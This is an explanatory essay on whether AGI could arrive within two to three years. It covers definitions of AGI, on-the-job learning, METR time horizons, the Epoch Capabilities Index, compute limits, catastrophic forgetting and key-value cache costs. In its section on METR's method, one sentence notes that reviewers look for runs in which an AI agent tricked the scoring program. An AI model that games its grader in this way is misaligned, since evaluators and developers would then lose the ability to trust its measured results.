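# Whether AGI Within Two to Three Years Is Plausible, and the Scenario of Human-Level Reasoning With Weaker Online Learning

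## What would count as AGI, and what does online learning mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does virtually all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. No system had reached that level by December 2026. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it, and some researchers expect them to succeed within two to three years, by the end of 2028 or 2029. Others expect systems that reason at least as well as people by then, but still do not learn on the job as people do. How much that shortfall matters depends on how one defines AGI and on what learning means for such systems.

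### How a language model is made and used

Most of the systems in question are large language models, programs that take in and produce text and, increasingly, images and computer actions. A language model is a neural network, which is a very large number of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, the weights start as random numbers, and training gradually adjusts them until the network's outputs become useful.

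Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and each error shifts its weights slightly. Developers then collect people's ratings of the model's answers and adjust the weights to make preferred answers more likely. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, such as adding a missing feature to a program, and its weights shift to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

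Then the developers release the model and freeze the weights. A user who tells the released model that it did a good job doesn't change the weights. The user can change the contents of the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one time. This text includes the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own working. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, had room for about two million tokens, or some 25 novels by Transformer's estimate. A new session starts with an empty window and the same weights.

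### Learning in context, from notes and in the weights

Suppose an insurance firm hires a claims handler and, in the same week, starts using an AI assistant for the same work. On Monday the manager tells both that a certain hospital sends every bill twice and that they should ignore the second copy.

For the rest of the session, the assistant ignores the second copies. This is in-context learning, in which the model adapts to information in its context window but its weights don't change. It works with examples as well as instructions, so the manager could instead paste in ten old claims with their decisions, and the assistant would follow the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated this ability in 2020.

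On Tuesday the manager opens a new session, and the assistant pays the hospital twice. The usual remedy is for software to save the rule as a note in a file and load it into the context window next time, or to search a database for entries that seem relevant. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories. A note holds only what a person or the model wrote down, and it helps only if the software finds it at the right moment.

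The human claims handler, by contrast, picks up knowledge from her work, most of which she could not write down. After six months and many hundreds of claims, she notices when one looks odd and can cope with a hospital she has never dealt with. The nearest equivalent in the assistant would be a change to its weights based on the claims it had processed. Developers can do this by training the model again, or by training a small set of extra weights on top of the frozen ones, a method known as low-rank adaptation. Either way, people have to set up and run the training separately, because handling claims does not by itself change the assistant's weights.

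Online learning means lasting improvement from experience while a system is in use. The research field that pursues it is called continual learning. Writers disagree about whether a model's weights have to change. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, defines continual learning as updating a model's weights from deployment. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, judge a system by what it can accomplish, whatever the mechanism.

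The choice of definition could decide whether a system counts as learning. Patel describes, but doubts, the optimists' view that a long enough context window might hold an employee's first six months of experience. If that worked, and the assistant improved as much over those months as the claims handler did, it would have learned on the job without any change to its weights. When asking whether AI can do a job, it makes more sense to define learning by its result, because the employer cares about the improvement, not where the machine stores it.

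Burnell and colleagues also separate learning from memory. An assistant that is corrected forty times and never infers the underlying rule has failed to learn, but if it learns the rule on Monday and has lost it by Tuesday, its memory has failed. They note that many current systems learn only in training or in context, and hold that robust AI should acquire new skills over time and retain them.

### What people mean by AGI

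Burnell and colleagues trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and then to Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. Legg suggested it as the title of a book co-edited by Ben Goertzel. Learning after construction was already part of the idea in that book, which required an AGI to learn to solve problems unknown to it when it was made.

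Some definitions compare AI with the human mind one ability at a time. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties, with learning, memory and reasoning as separate entries. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system above the sample's median on all ten faculties would match at least half of those people in each faculty, and one in the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, turns a similar list into a percentage score. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework as grading how well and how widely a system performs, and treating autonomy separately. The framework sets no single threshold.

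A second family of definitions is based on jobs. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses much the same wording but acknowledges that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how many make "most". A narrower version covers only remote work, the jobs that a person can do entirely through a computer, so a system could meet it without any physical abilities.

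The most demanding definition of AGI covers every occupation, including physical work such as plumbing and nursing. A 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording matters. Their median date was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. Read literally, the two targets overlap almost entirely, since occupations are made of tasks, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how people interpret the question. Individual forecasters also treat the targets differently. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gives roughly a 20% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, but his median for full automation is 2040.

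The date of AGI also depends on which event counts as its arrival. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its wide use and from visible effects on the economy. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors. Software spreads much faster, but a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 could still both be right. Claims about AGI in two to three years nearly always refer to first existence.

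### Automated Coder, Superhuman AI Researcher and Top-Expert-Dominating AI

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, has largely replaced the term AGI with narrower milestones. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines these milestones by what an AI company could manage without.

An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Under the model's exact definition, the company could remove every human coder and still work as fast as it would with human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of its computing power to replace them.

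Writing code is only part of AI research. The work also requires choosing directions, picking experiments and drawing the right lessons from them, a skill that researchers call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has research taste at the level of the company's best human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at the point where the company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI.

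Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), the milestone closest to AGI, is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under the model's test, the system must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

None of these milestones requires a robot. A SAR is always an AC by definition, but an AC that programs superbly could still choose experiments too badly to be a SAR. A SAR can also arrive without a TED-AI, since skill in machine learning research does not guarantee skill in negotiation or in running a law practice. A TED-AI that is not also a SAR is close to impossible, because AI research is cognitive work that people can do remotely.

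The definitions differ in how much online learning they require, and for TED-AI the requirement depends on whose wording one uses. Sarma and colleagues include the ability to adapt flexibly to new situations and learn new skills, so an AI that learned poorly on the job would not qualify. The AI Futures Project's test allows three months of preparation, which on a natural reading developers could spend training the system for the jobs it is about to take over. An AI with weak online learning might then pass, at least until the jobs changed.

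### The intermediate scenario

In the intermediate scenario, which lies between today's models and AGI, AI reasons at or above human level across many fields but learns from its own experience less well than people do.

The statement has two parts, and a system can do well on one but poorly on the other. The first is how well it works within a single session, given a problem and the relevant material. The second is how much it carries over from one session to the next. In the insurance firm, the assistant might settle any single claim better than the best human handler, and might even work out a strange new kind of claim in an afternoon, yet be no better at the job in its second year than in its first. Weak learning could still include some improvement from stored notes and occasional retraining, though less than a person would gain from the same experience. The distinction between the two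 parts also becomes less clear as sessions get longer, because an assistant that could keep one session going for a year would have little left to carry over.

Such a system would fall short of AGI by Burnell and colleagues' standard, however well it reasoned, because an AI that lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties lacks the generality of human intelligence. How much work it could do is a separate question, and they say the link between each faculty and real-world performance still needs evidence.

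The strongest models of December 2026 show human-level reasoning in some fields but not in others. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* that in October OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, along with many others, using an average of three hours of computing per question. One of its models solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August, up from under 1% in February. These are mostly well-defined problems whose answers a computer or an experiment can check. Results on other kinds of work are much less consistent. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, observes that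 GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor, and he judges current AI worse than people at almost everything across the whole range of human work.

Much of the argument about the next few years concerns three claims. The first is that current trends will soon lead to AGI. AI companies are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of settings will produce a general ability to solve problems, and that more of this training will gradually reduce the remaining weaknesses.

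Others argue that weak learning stands between current models and AGI. Patel (2025) argued from his own attempts to use language models on transcripts and video clips that they may start out better than an average person at a task but do not improve with practice as a person would. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reviewed the abilities that models then lacked and concluded that ordinary engineering could supply all of them except this kind of learning, which they thought needed a breakthrough.

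The remaining claim is that automated AI research would solve the online learning problem. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project considers online learning one of the two most plausible limits of present methods, but doubts that AI needs it at a human level to speed up AI research dramatically. Larger versions of current systems might do nearly all of that research using huge files of notes, regular updates to the weights and lessons pooled from every copy in use. He expects faster research to lead soon to new methods, including better ways of learning. Patel, who argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a huge problem, now makes a similar case. The argument holds only if a system can do AI research at the highest level without learning from its work the way the claims handler learns from hers.

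## How far would current trends carry AI in two to three years?

The case for AGI by 2028 or 2029 rests largely on two measures that have risen steadily for years. One is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. If both keep rising at recent rates, by the end of 2028 AI will complete software projects that take a person months. Whether AI is close to AGI by then depends on how well the tests represent real work and whether developers can keep increasing the computing power behind the growth.

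### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. At the start of 2026, its test suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a program that scores the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks. It uses the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts as the task's length. For the remaining tasks, it relies on estimates.

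METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, which is a model combined with software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it tricked the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, or h divided by 4^(1/b).

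Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Those two values imply that the odds of success roughly halve each time the task length doubles. The model would complete about two-thirds of eight-hour tasks and one-third of 32-hour tasks. By the same calculation, it would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks, but the calculation supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's argument in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that reliability is the main weakness of these systems.

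A time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success also varies between tasks of the same length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an agent has an even chance at each one. In repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

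### Recent values and doubling times

The table combines figures from METR (2026) with later ones from several writers. The result for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
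| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 16 to 17 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reported November 2026 | About a work week | Not given |

The intervals widened because the best models were solving nearly every task in the suite. METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November 2026 it added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presented the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, presumably at 50% reliability, and that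 horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on the starting year. In January 2026, METR put it at 196 days, or roughly seven months, for the whole period since 2019, but at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 each year, while a four-month one multiplies it by 8. In spring 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

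The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because its estimates for old models dropped and those for new ones rose. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Most human times in the November suite are also estimates.

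Errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans probably affect the level of its time horizons more than their growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of the uncertain times. No version changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The check could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and alter the growth rate.

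Another problem is that the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with far less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Models covered much of that easier range in 2023 and 2024, so their horizons make progress in those years look faster than it was. The trend has continued past 30 minutes, though. Horizons rose twentyfold, from o3's two hours to GPT-6 Astra's work week, in at most 19 months, doubling every four and a half months or less.

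### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only briefly, because models soon go from failing most of it to passing most of it, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit the known results. The index can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both, much as a rating system can compare chess players who have never met. Epoch AI set the arbitrary scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

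In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score on its index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November its *Epoch Brief* gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. The increase has been steeper inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's own version of the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributes this acceleration mostly to AI's help with research.

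*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the author and investor Ramez Naam, gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. That matches METR's recent trend, but it is only partly independent evidence, because the rule is based on models in METR's sample and many of the benchmarks in the index also consist of questions with checkable answers.

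### Extending the trend to 2028 and 2029

A simple extrapolation needs a starting horizon and a doubling time. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for GPT-6 Astra, its 80% horizon is about 10 hours. Naam's conversion from the ECI implies about nine hours for OpenAI's systems.

November 2026 to December 2028 is 25 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles 6.25 times in that period, growing 76-fold to about 760 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches about 120 hours. The next table extends the calculation by a year and adds METR's latest doubling time, counting a work year as 2,000 hours.

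| Doubling time | 80% horizon in December 2028 | 80% horizon in December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 1,230 hours (7 months of work) | 12,400 hours (6 years) |
| 4 months | 760 hours (4 to 5 months) | 6,100 hours (3 years) |
| 7 months | 120 hours (3 weeks) | 390 hours (10 weeks) |

The starting point matters less than the doubling time. Starting instead from Mythos Preview's 4 hours in April 2026 gives about 1,020 hours in December 2028 on the faster trend and 95 hours on the slower one. Naam also cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can already complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Even if that estimate assumes an 80% success rate, it brings the results forward by only about seven months on the faster trend and a year on the slower one.

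No one knows what horizon would amount to AGI, or even to fully automated coding. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo lowered his median requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three work years to one work year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching that from 10 hours takes 7.6 doublings. AI would get there in mid-2029 on the four-month trend and in spring 2031 on the seven-month trend. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the uncertainty over the required horizon a huge weakness of the method and doubt that any finite horizon has to correspond to an Automated Coder.

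They also note strong disagreement about whether growth will become faster than exponential. The doublings would have to get shorter at some point for AI to match people at work of every length, because such an AI would have no finite time horizon, and a quantity that keeps doubling at a fixed interval never becomes infinite. This argument doesn't show that the doublings will shorten by 2029, or that present methods will bring AI to that level. When METR compared curves in March 2025, a plain exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line or one particular faster-than-exponential curve.

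### From benchmark tasks to real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents complete its own researchers' tasks. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

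These numbers allow a rough comparison with METR's trend. If typical tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark, but the 80% horizon would have risen only from about 13 minutes to 17. This estimate is crude because it rests on two points, but Naam reaches a similar result from OpenAI's more detailed data. After allowing for impossible tasks and faulty tools, he puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes and finds that it grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October. He puts Google's 80% horizon at nine minutes.

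Agents at OpenAI have therefore become much better at long tasks while still failing at many short ones, probably because some of the failures have little to do with length. An agent can fail at a 15-minute job because it doesn't know what a colleague meant by a request, or why the team abandoned an approach last spring. The researcher who assigned the job knows these things from having worked there.

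An 80% horizon of one work year is almost 13 doublings from 16 minutes. Even at four months per doubling, agents would not reach it until early 2031. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI and METR measure task length differently. METR's lengths describe how long a task takes someone new to the project, and by one estimate that Naam cites, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's 16 minutes might therefore correspond to as much as 160 on METR's scale, which would make the date about a year earlier. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because the 80% horizon has recently been doubling much more slowly than every four months.

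METR's tasks also leave out several common features of a job. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, no task involves other people or agents, few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and a mistake has severe consequences in very few of them. He also objects to the small and unrepresentative sample of human testers, and concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion goes too far, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different levels, and the OpenAI figures show rapid gains on real research tasks. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the scoring program.

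The November suite includes a few tasks that require judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use in its research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are not yet enough tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgment.

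The benchmark's largest omission is learning over months. An agent begins each task with no memory of the others, and METR compares it with a new hire or freelancer who has little or no knowledge of the project. In the insurance firm, this would mean comparing the AI assistant with the claims handler on her first day. The assistant could match her then and still fall further behind every month, and its time horizon would not change.

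A person who spends 760 hours, or about four and a half months of work, on one project learns a great deal along the way and uses it in the later stages. METR's example of a task of several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. On the longer project, an agent would need some substitute for months of learning, so an accurate measurement at that length would test an ability that short tasks leave out. The existing trend comes almost entirely from tasks that take less than a few days, so it cannot show whether growth will continue once such learning becomes necessary.

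### The inputs behind the trends

Developers have produced these gains by increasing or improving several inputs at once. They have pretrained models with more computing power (compute), which allows for larger models and more text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Developers have also added reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, and they let models use more compute when answering, by writing out long chains of reasoning or trying several approaches.

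Agent software is another source of improvement. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools that run and check code, more than to larger models. METR's tests suggest that this software sometimes matters. When METR moved the same models and tasks from one testing system to another, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78. Of the five models it compared, only o3 and GPT-4o did significantly worse.

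RL may be the hardest input for developers to keep scaling. Until recently it used a tiny share of training compute, so companies could increase it many times over at little extra cost. Once RL accounts for about half of the total, another tenfold increase in RL makes the training run more than five times as expensive.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated how much RL compute a large gain would require. He used OpenAI's published charts of scores on a mathematics competition by o1, its first reasoning model. Raising the score from about 20% to 80% took either roughly 100 times as much computation per answer or 10,000 times as much RL training, so 10 times as much computation per answer achieved as much as 100 times as much RL training. Earlier research had found that about 1,000 times more computation per answer matches the benefit of 100 times more pretraining,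 which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Ord combined the two ratios and concluded that a gain of that size from RL alone would require about a million times more RL compute.

Companies could afford the first millionfold increase because they started from almost nothing, but they cannot afford a second. However, Ord's estimate relies on a few published charts for one early model, and better training methods could change the ratio. In the year since he wrote, time horizons have kept doubling about every four months. The gains could have come from the other inputs, so this doesn't refute him, but it shows that the cost of RL has not yet slowed overall progress.

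Running AI models has become much cheaper. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* reports that the cost of a correct answer on a test of graduate-level science fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A developer can now let a model work on a problem for far longer on the same budget. However, the saving applies to a fixed level of performance, and the strongest models cost much more to run.

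### Limits on compute around 2030

Training compute cannot keep growing four- or fivefold a year for long. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined electricity, chip manufacturing, training data and delays in moving data between chips. It concluded that a training run about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with power and chips the tightest constraints. Growth could therefore continue at recent rates through the end of 2029.

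After that, money becomes a problem too. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If a run costs $1 billion today, at that rate the largest runs would cost about $33 billion in 2030 and $1.1 trillion in 2034. Companies would also have to build power stations and chip factories on a matching scale, which takes years. Compute growth would have to slow unless AI was by then earning enough to pay for all this.

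Patel argued in 2025 that the expected slowdown in compute growth concentrates the chance of AGI in this decade. While compute is growing quickly, each year brings a large increase in capability and therefore a large chance of reaching AGI. Once growth slows, progress has to come mainly from better methods, and the chance in any one year falls. Todd has made much the same argument, and expects the slowdown to begin between about 2028 and 2032.

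One weakness of the argument is its treatment of algorithms. Better algorithms already account for a large part of progress, and METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If AI makes research much faster, progress could stay fast with a fixed supply of chips, though experiments also need compute. The limit also lowers the chance of AGI in the years after 2029 without raising the chance by 2029, so a forecaster who accepts it should expect AGI either fairly soon or, if the present methods fall short, possibly much later.

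## Why do today's models not learn on the job as people do?

A model could keep what it learns from its work in its weights, in its context window or in written notes. Updating the weights on new material tends to damage old abilities, a context window long enough for a year of work is expensive, and notes leave out much of what experience teaches. Learning also requires some sign of which actions were good, and real jobs provide few clear ones. AI companies also have commercial and security reasons to keep a released model's weights fixed. A few of these obstacles are fundamental, but most are matters of cost or engineering.

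### New training disturbs old abilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when training on new material changes a network's weights. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 demonstration by the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen. They trained a small network on 17 sums that include a one, such as 1 + 6, until it got them all right, and then only on 17 sums that include a two. Its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People forget much more gradually. In an earlier experiment, volunteers who learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables, forgot the old pairs slowly.

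The network forgets because it uses the same weights for everything. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Task A requires an output of 2 for the input (1, 1), which the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 achieve. Task B requires an output of 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects the output for B, so training on B raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now outputs 4 on task A instead of 2.

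Yet the weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would solve both tasks. Training on B alone doesn't find them, because B's errors contain no information about A, but alternating between the two tasks does. The same is true of larger networks that learn by gradually changing their weights. *A complementary systems account of word learning* explains that such a network can safely take in new material only over many presentations, mixed with examples of the old.

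*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) repeated the demonstration with a small language model. The model learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do a second kind of addition, one after another. Under ordinary training, its accuracy on each old task collapsed as it learned the next. When the researchers mixed in examples of the old tasks that the model had generated, it forgot nothing.

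This kind of forgetting is therefore an engineering problem, and becomes unavoidable only when a network is nearly full. Models can store roughly two to four bits of information per weight. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens of text, which used up most of its capacity, and found that it could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on far less text had room for both. Developers can make more room by using a larger network, but that costs more.

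How badly large models forget is less clear. *Transformer* describes catastrophic forgetting as no less inevitable in modern language models than in early toy networks. But Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models before and after further training and found mostly low to moderate forgetting. Larger models tended to forget less. The study checked individual questions from 12 benchmarks and corrected for lucky guesses. Checking individual questions catches forgetting that an average score can hide, since a model that forgets one president and learns another gets the same average. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, cite an earlier study in which forgetting got worse with size among models of 1 to 7 billion weights. They also cite evidence that some of the apparent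 loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

Learning on the job would be a harsher test than the training Harmon and colleagues examined. Developers choose the material for that training carefully and run it in a few large batches. The insurance firm's assistant would learn from a narrow stream of one firm's claims, perhaps every night. If each update erased 0.1% of its other abilities and nothing restored them, it would lose about 22% of those abilities over 250 working days.

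### How the brain combines fast and slow learning

People face the same conflict between taking in new material and keeping the old. In 1995, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed an influential explanation of how people manage it, the theory of complementary learning systems. According to the theory, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores each experience quickly and keeps it separate from similar ones. The neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, learns slowly from many experiences and stores them in overlapping patterns, much as a neural network does. The hippocampus later replays recent experiences, often during sleep, so the neocortex receives them gradually, mixed with older material.

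On this account, the claims handler can remember today's strange claim tomorrow because her hippocampus stored it at once. Her general sense of what makes a claim look strange changes over months, as her neocortex learns from hundreds of cases.

The division is probably not that sharp. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* notes that people can also learn general patterns within minutes, seemingly with help from the hippocampus. Some animals also forget severely. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second wait no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they had forgotten it. Rats that had learned both waits together could switch quickly between them.

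Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare a model's weights to the neocortex, and in-context learning combined with a long-term store to the hippocampus. Current models can already learn slowly, through changes to their weights, and quickly, in context. But they have no routine process for moving what they learn in context into the weights, so, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says, that learning is lost when the conversation ends. Nothing in the theory suggests that a machine couldn't have such a process, and several research groups are trying to build one.

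### The cost of keeping everything in context

Another option is never to end the conversation. The difficulty is that a model must store something for every token in its context window. To write a new token, it uses attention, a calculation that weighs the relevance of earlier tokens and combines information from them. For each earlier token it keeps two lists of numbers: a key, which it uses to judge relevance, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. It does this in every layer, or stage, of the network, and in several parallel units called heads within each layer. This store is the key-value cache, and its size for one token is:

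bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each list. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB

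The cache for one million tokens takes 328 GB, more than the memory of four Nvidia H100 chips, while the model's weights take only 140 GB. A job that produced 200 tokens of text a minute, roughly the pace of speech, would produce 24 million tokens in a working year of 2,000 hours. The cache for that one worker would take nearly 8 TB, or the memory of almost 100 chips.

The chips must also read the cache each time the model writes a token. An H100 reads 3.35 TB a second, so each new token would use about 2.3 seconds of one chip's time, and a 500-token email about 20 minutes. Spreading the work over 100 chips would produce the email faster but wouldn't make it cheaper.

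Newer architectures need much less memory for the keys and values. Some, such as DeepSeek-V2, compress them into a shorter list. Others keep a growing cache in only some layers, while the rest either attend only to recent tokens or use linear attention, which stores everything so far in a fixed amount of memory. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, 16 of the 64 layers keep a growing cache, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3 as 24 of 93, and estimates the size of its cache from assumptions about details that Moonshot has not published.

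*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that combines several of these savings. The model merges neighbouring tokens into one entry, shares entries between layers and stores most of the numbers in about 4 bits instead of 16. The table extends each model's figure to a working year.

| Model | Cache per token | One million tokens | 24 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
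| Llama-3-70B | 327,680 bytes | 328 GB | 7.9 TB |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69,120 bytes | 69 GB | 1.7 TB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65,536 bytes | 66 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Kimi K3 (estimate) | About 25,000 bytes | About 25 GB | About 0.6 TB |
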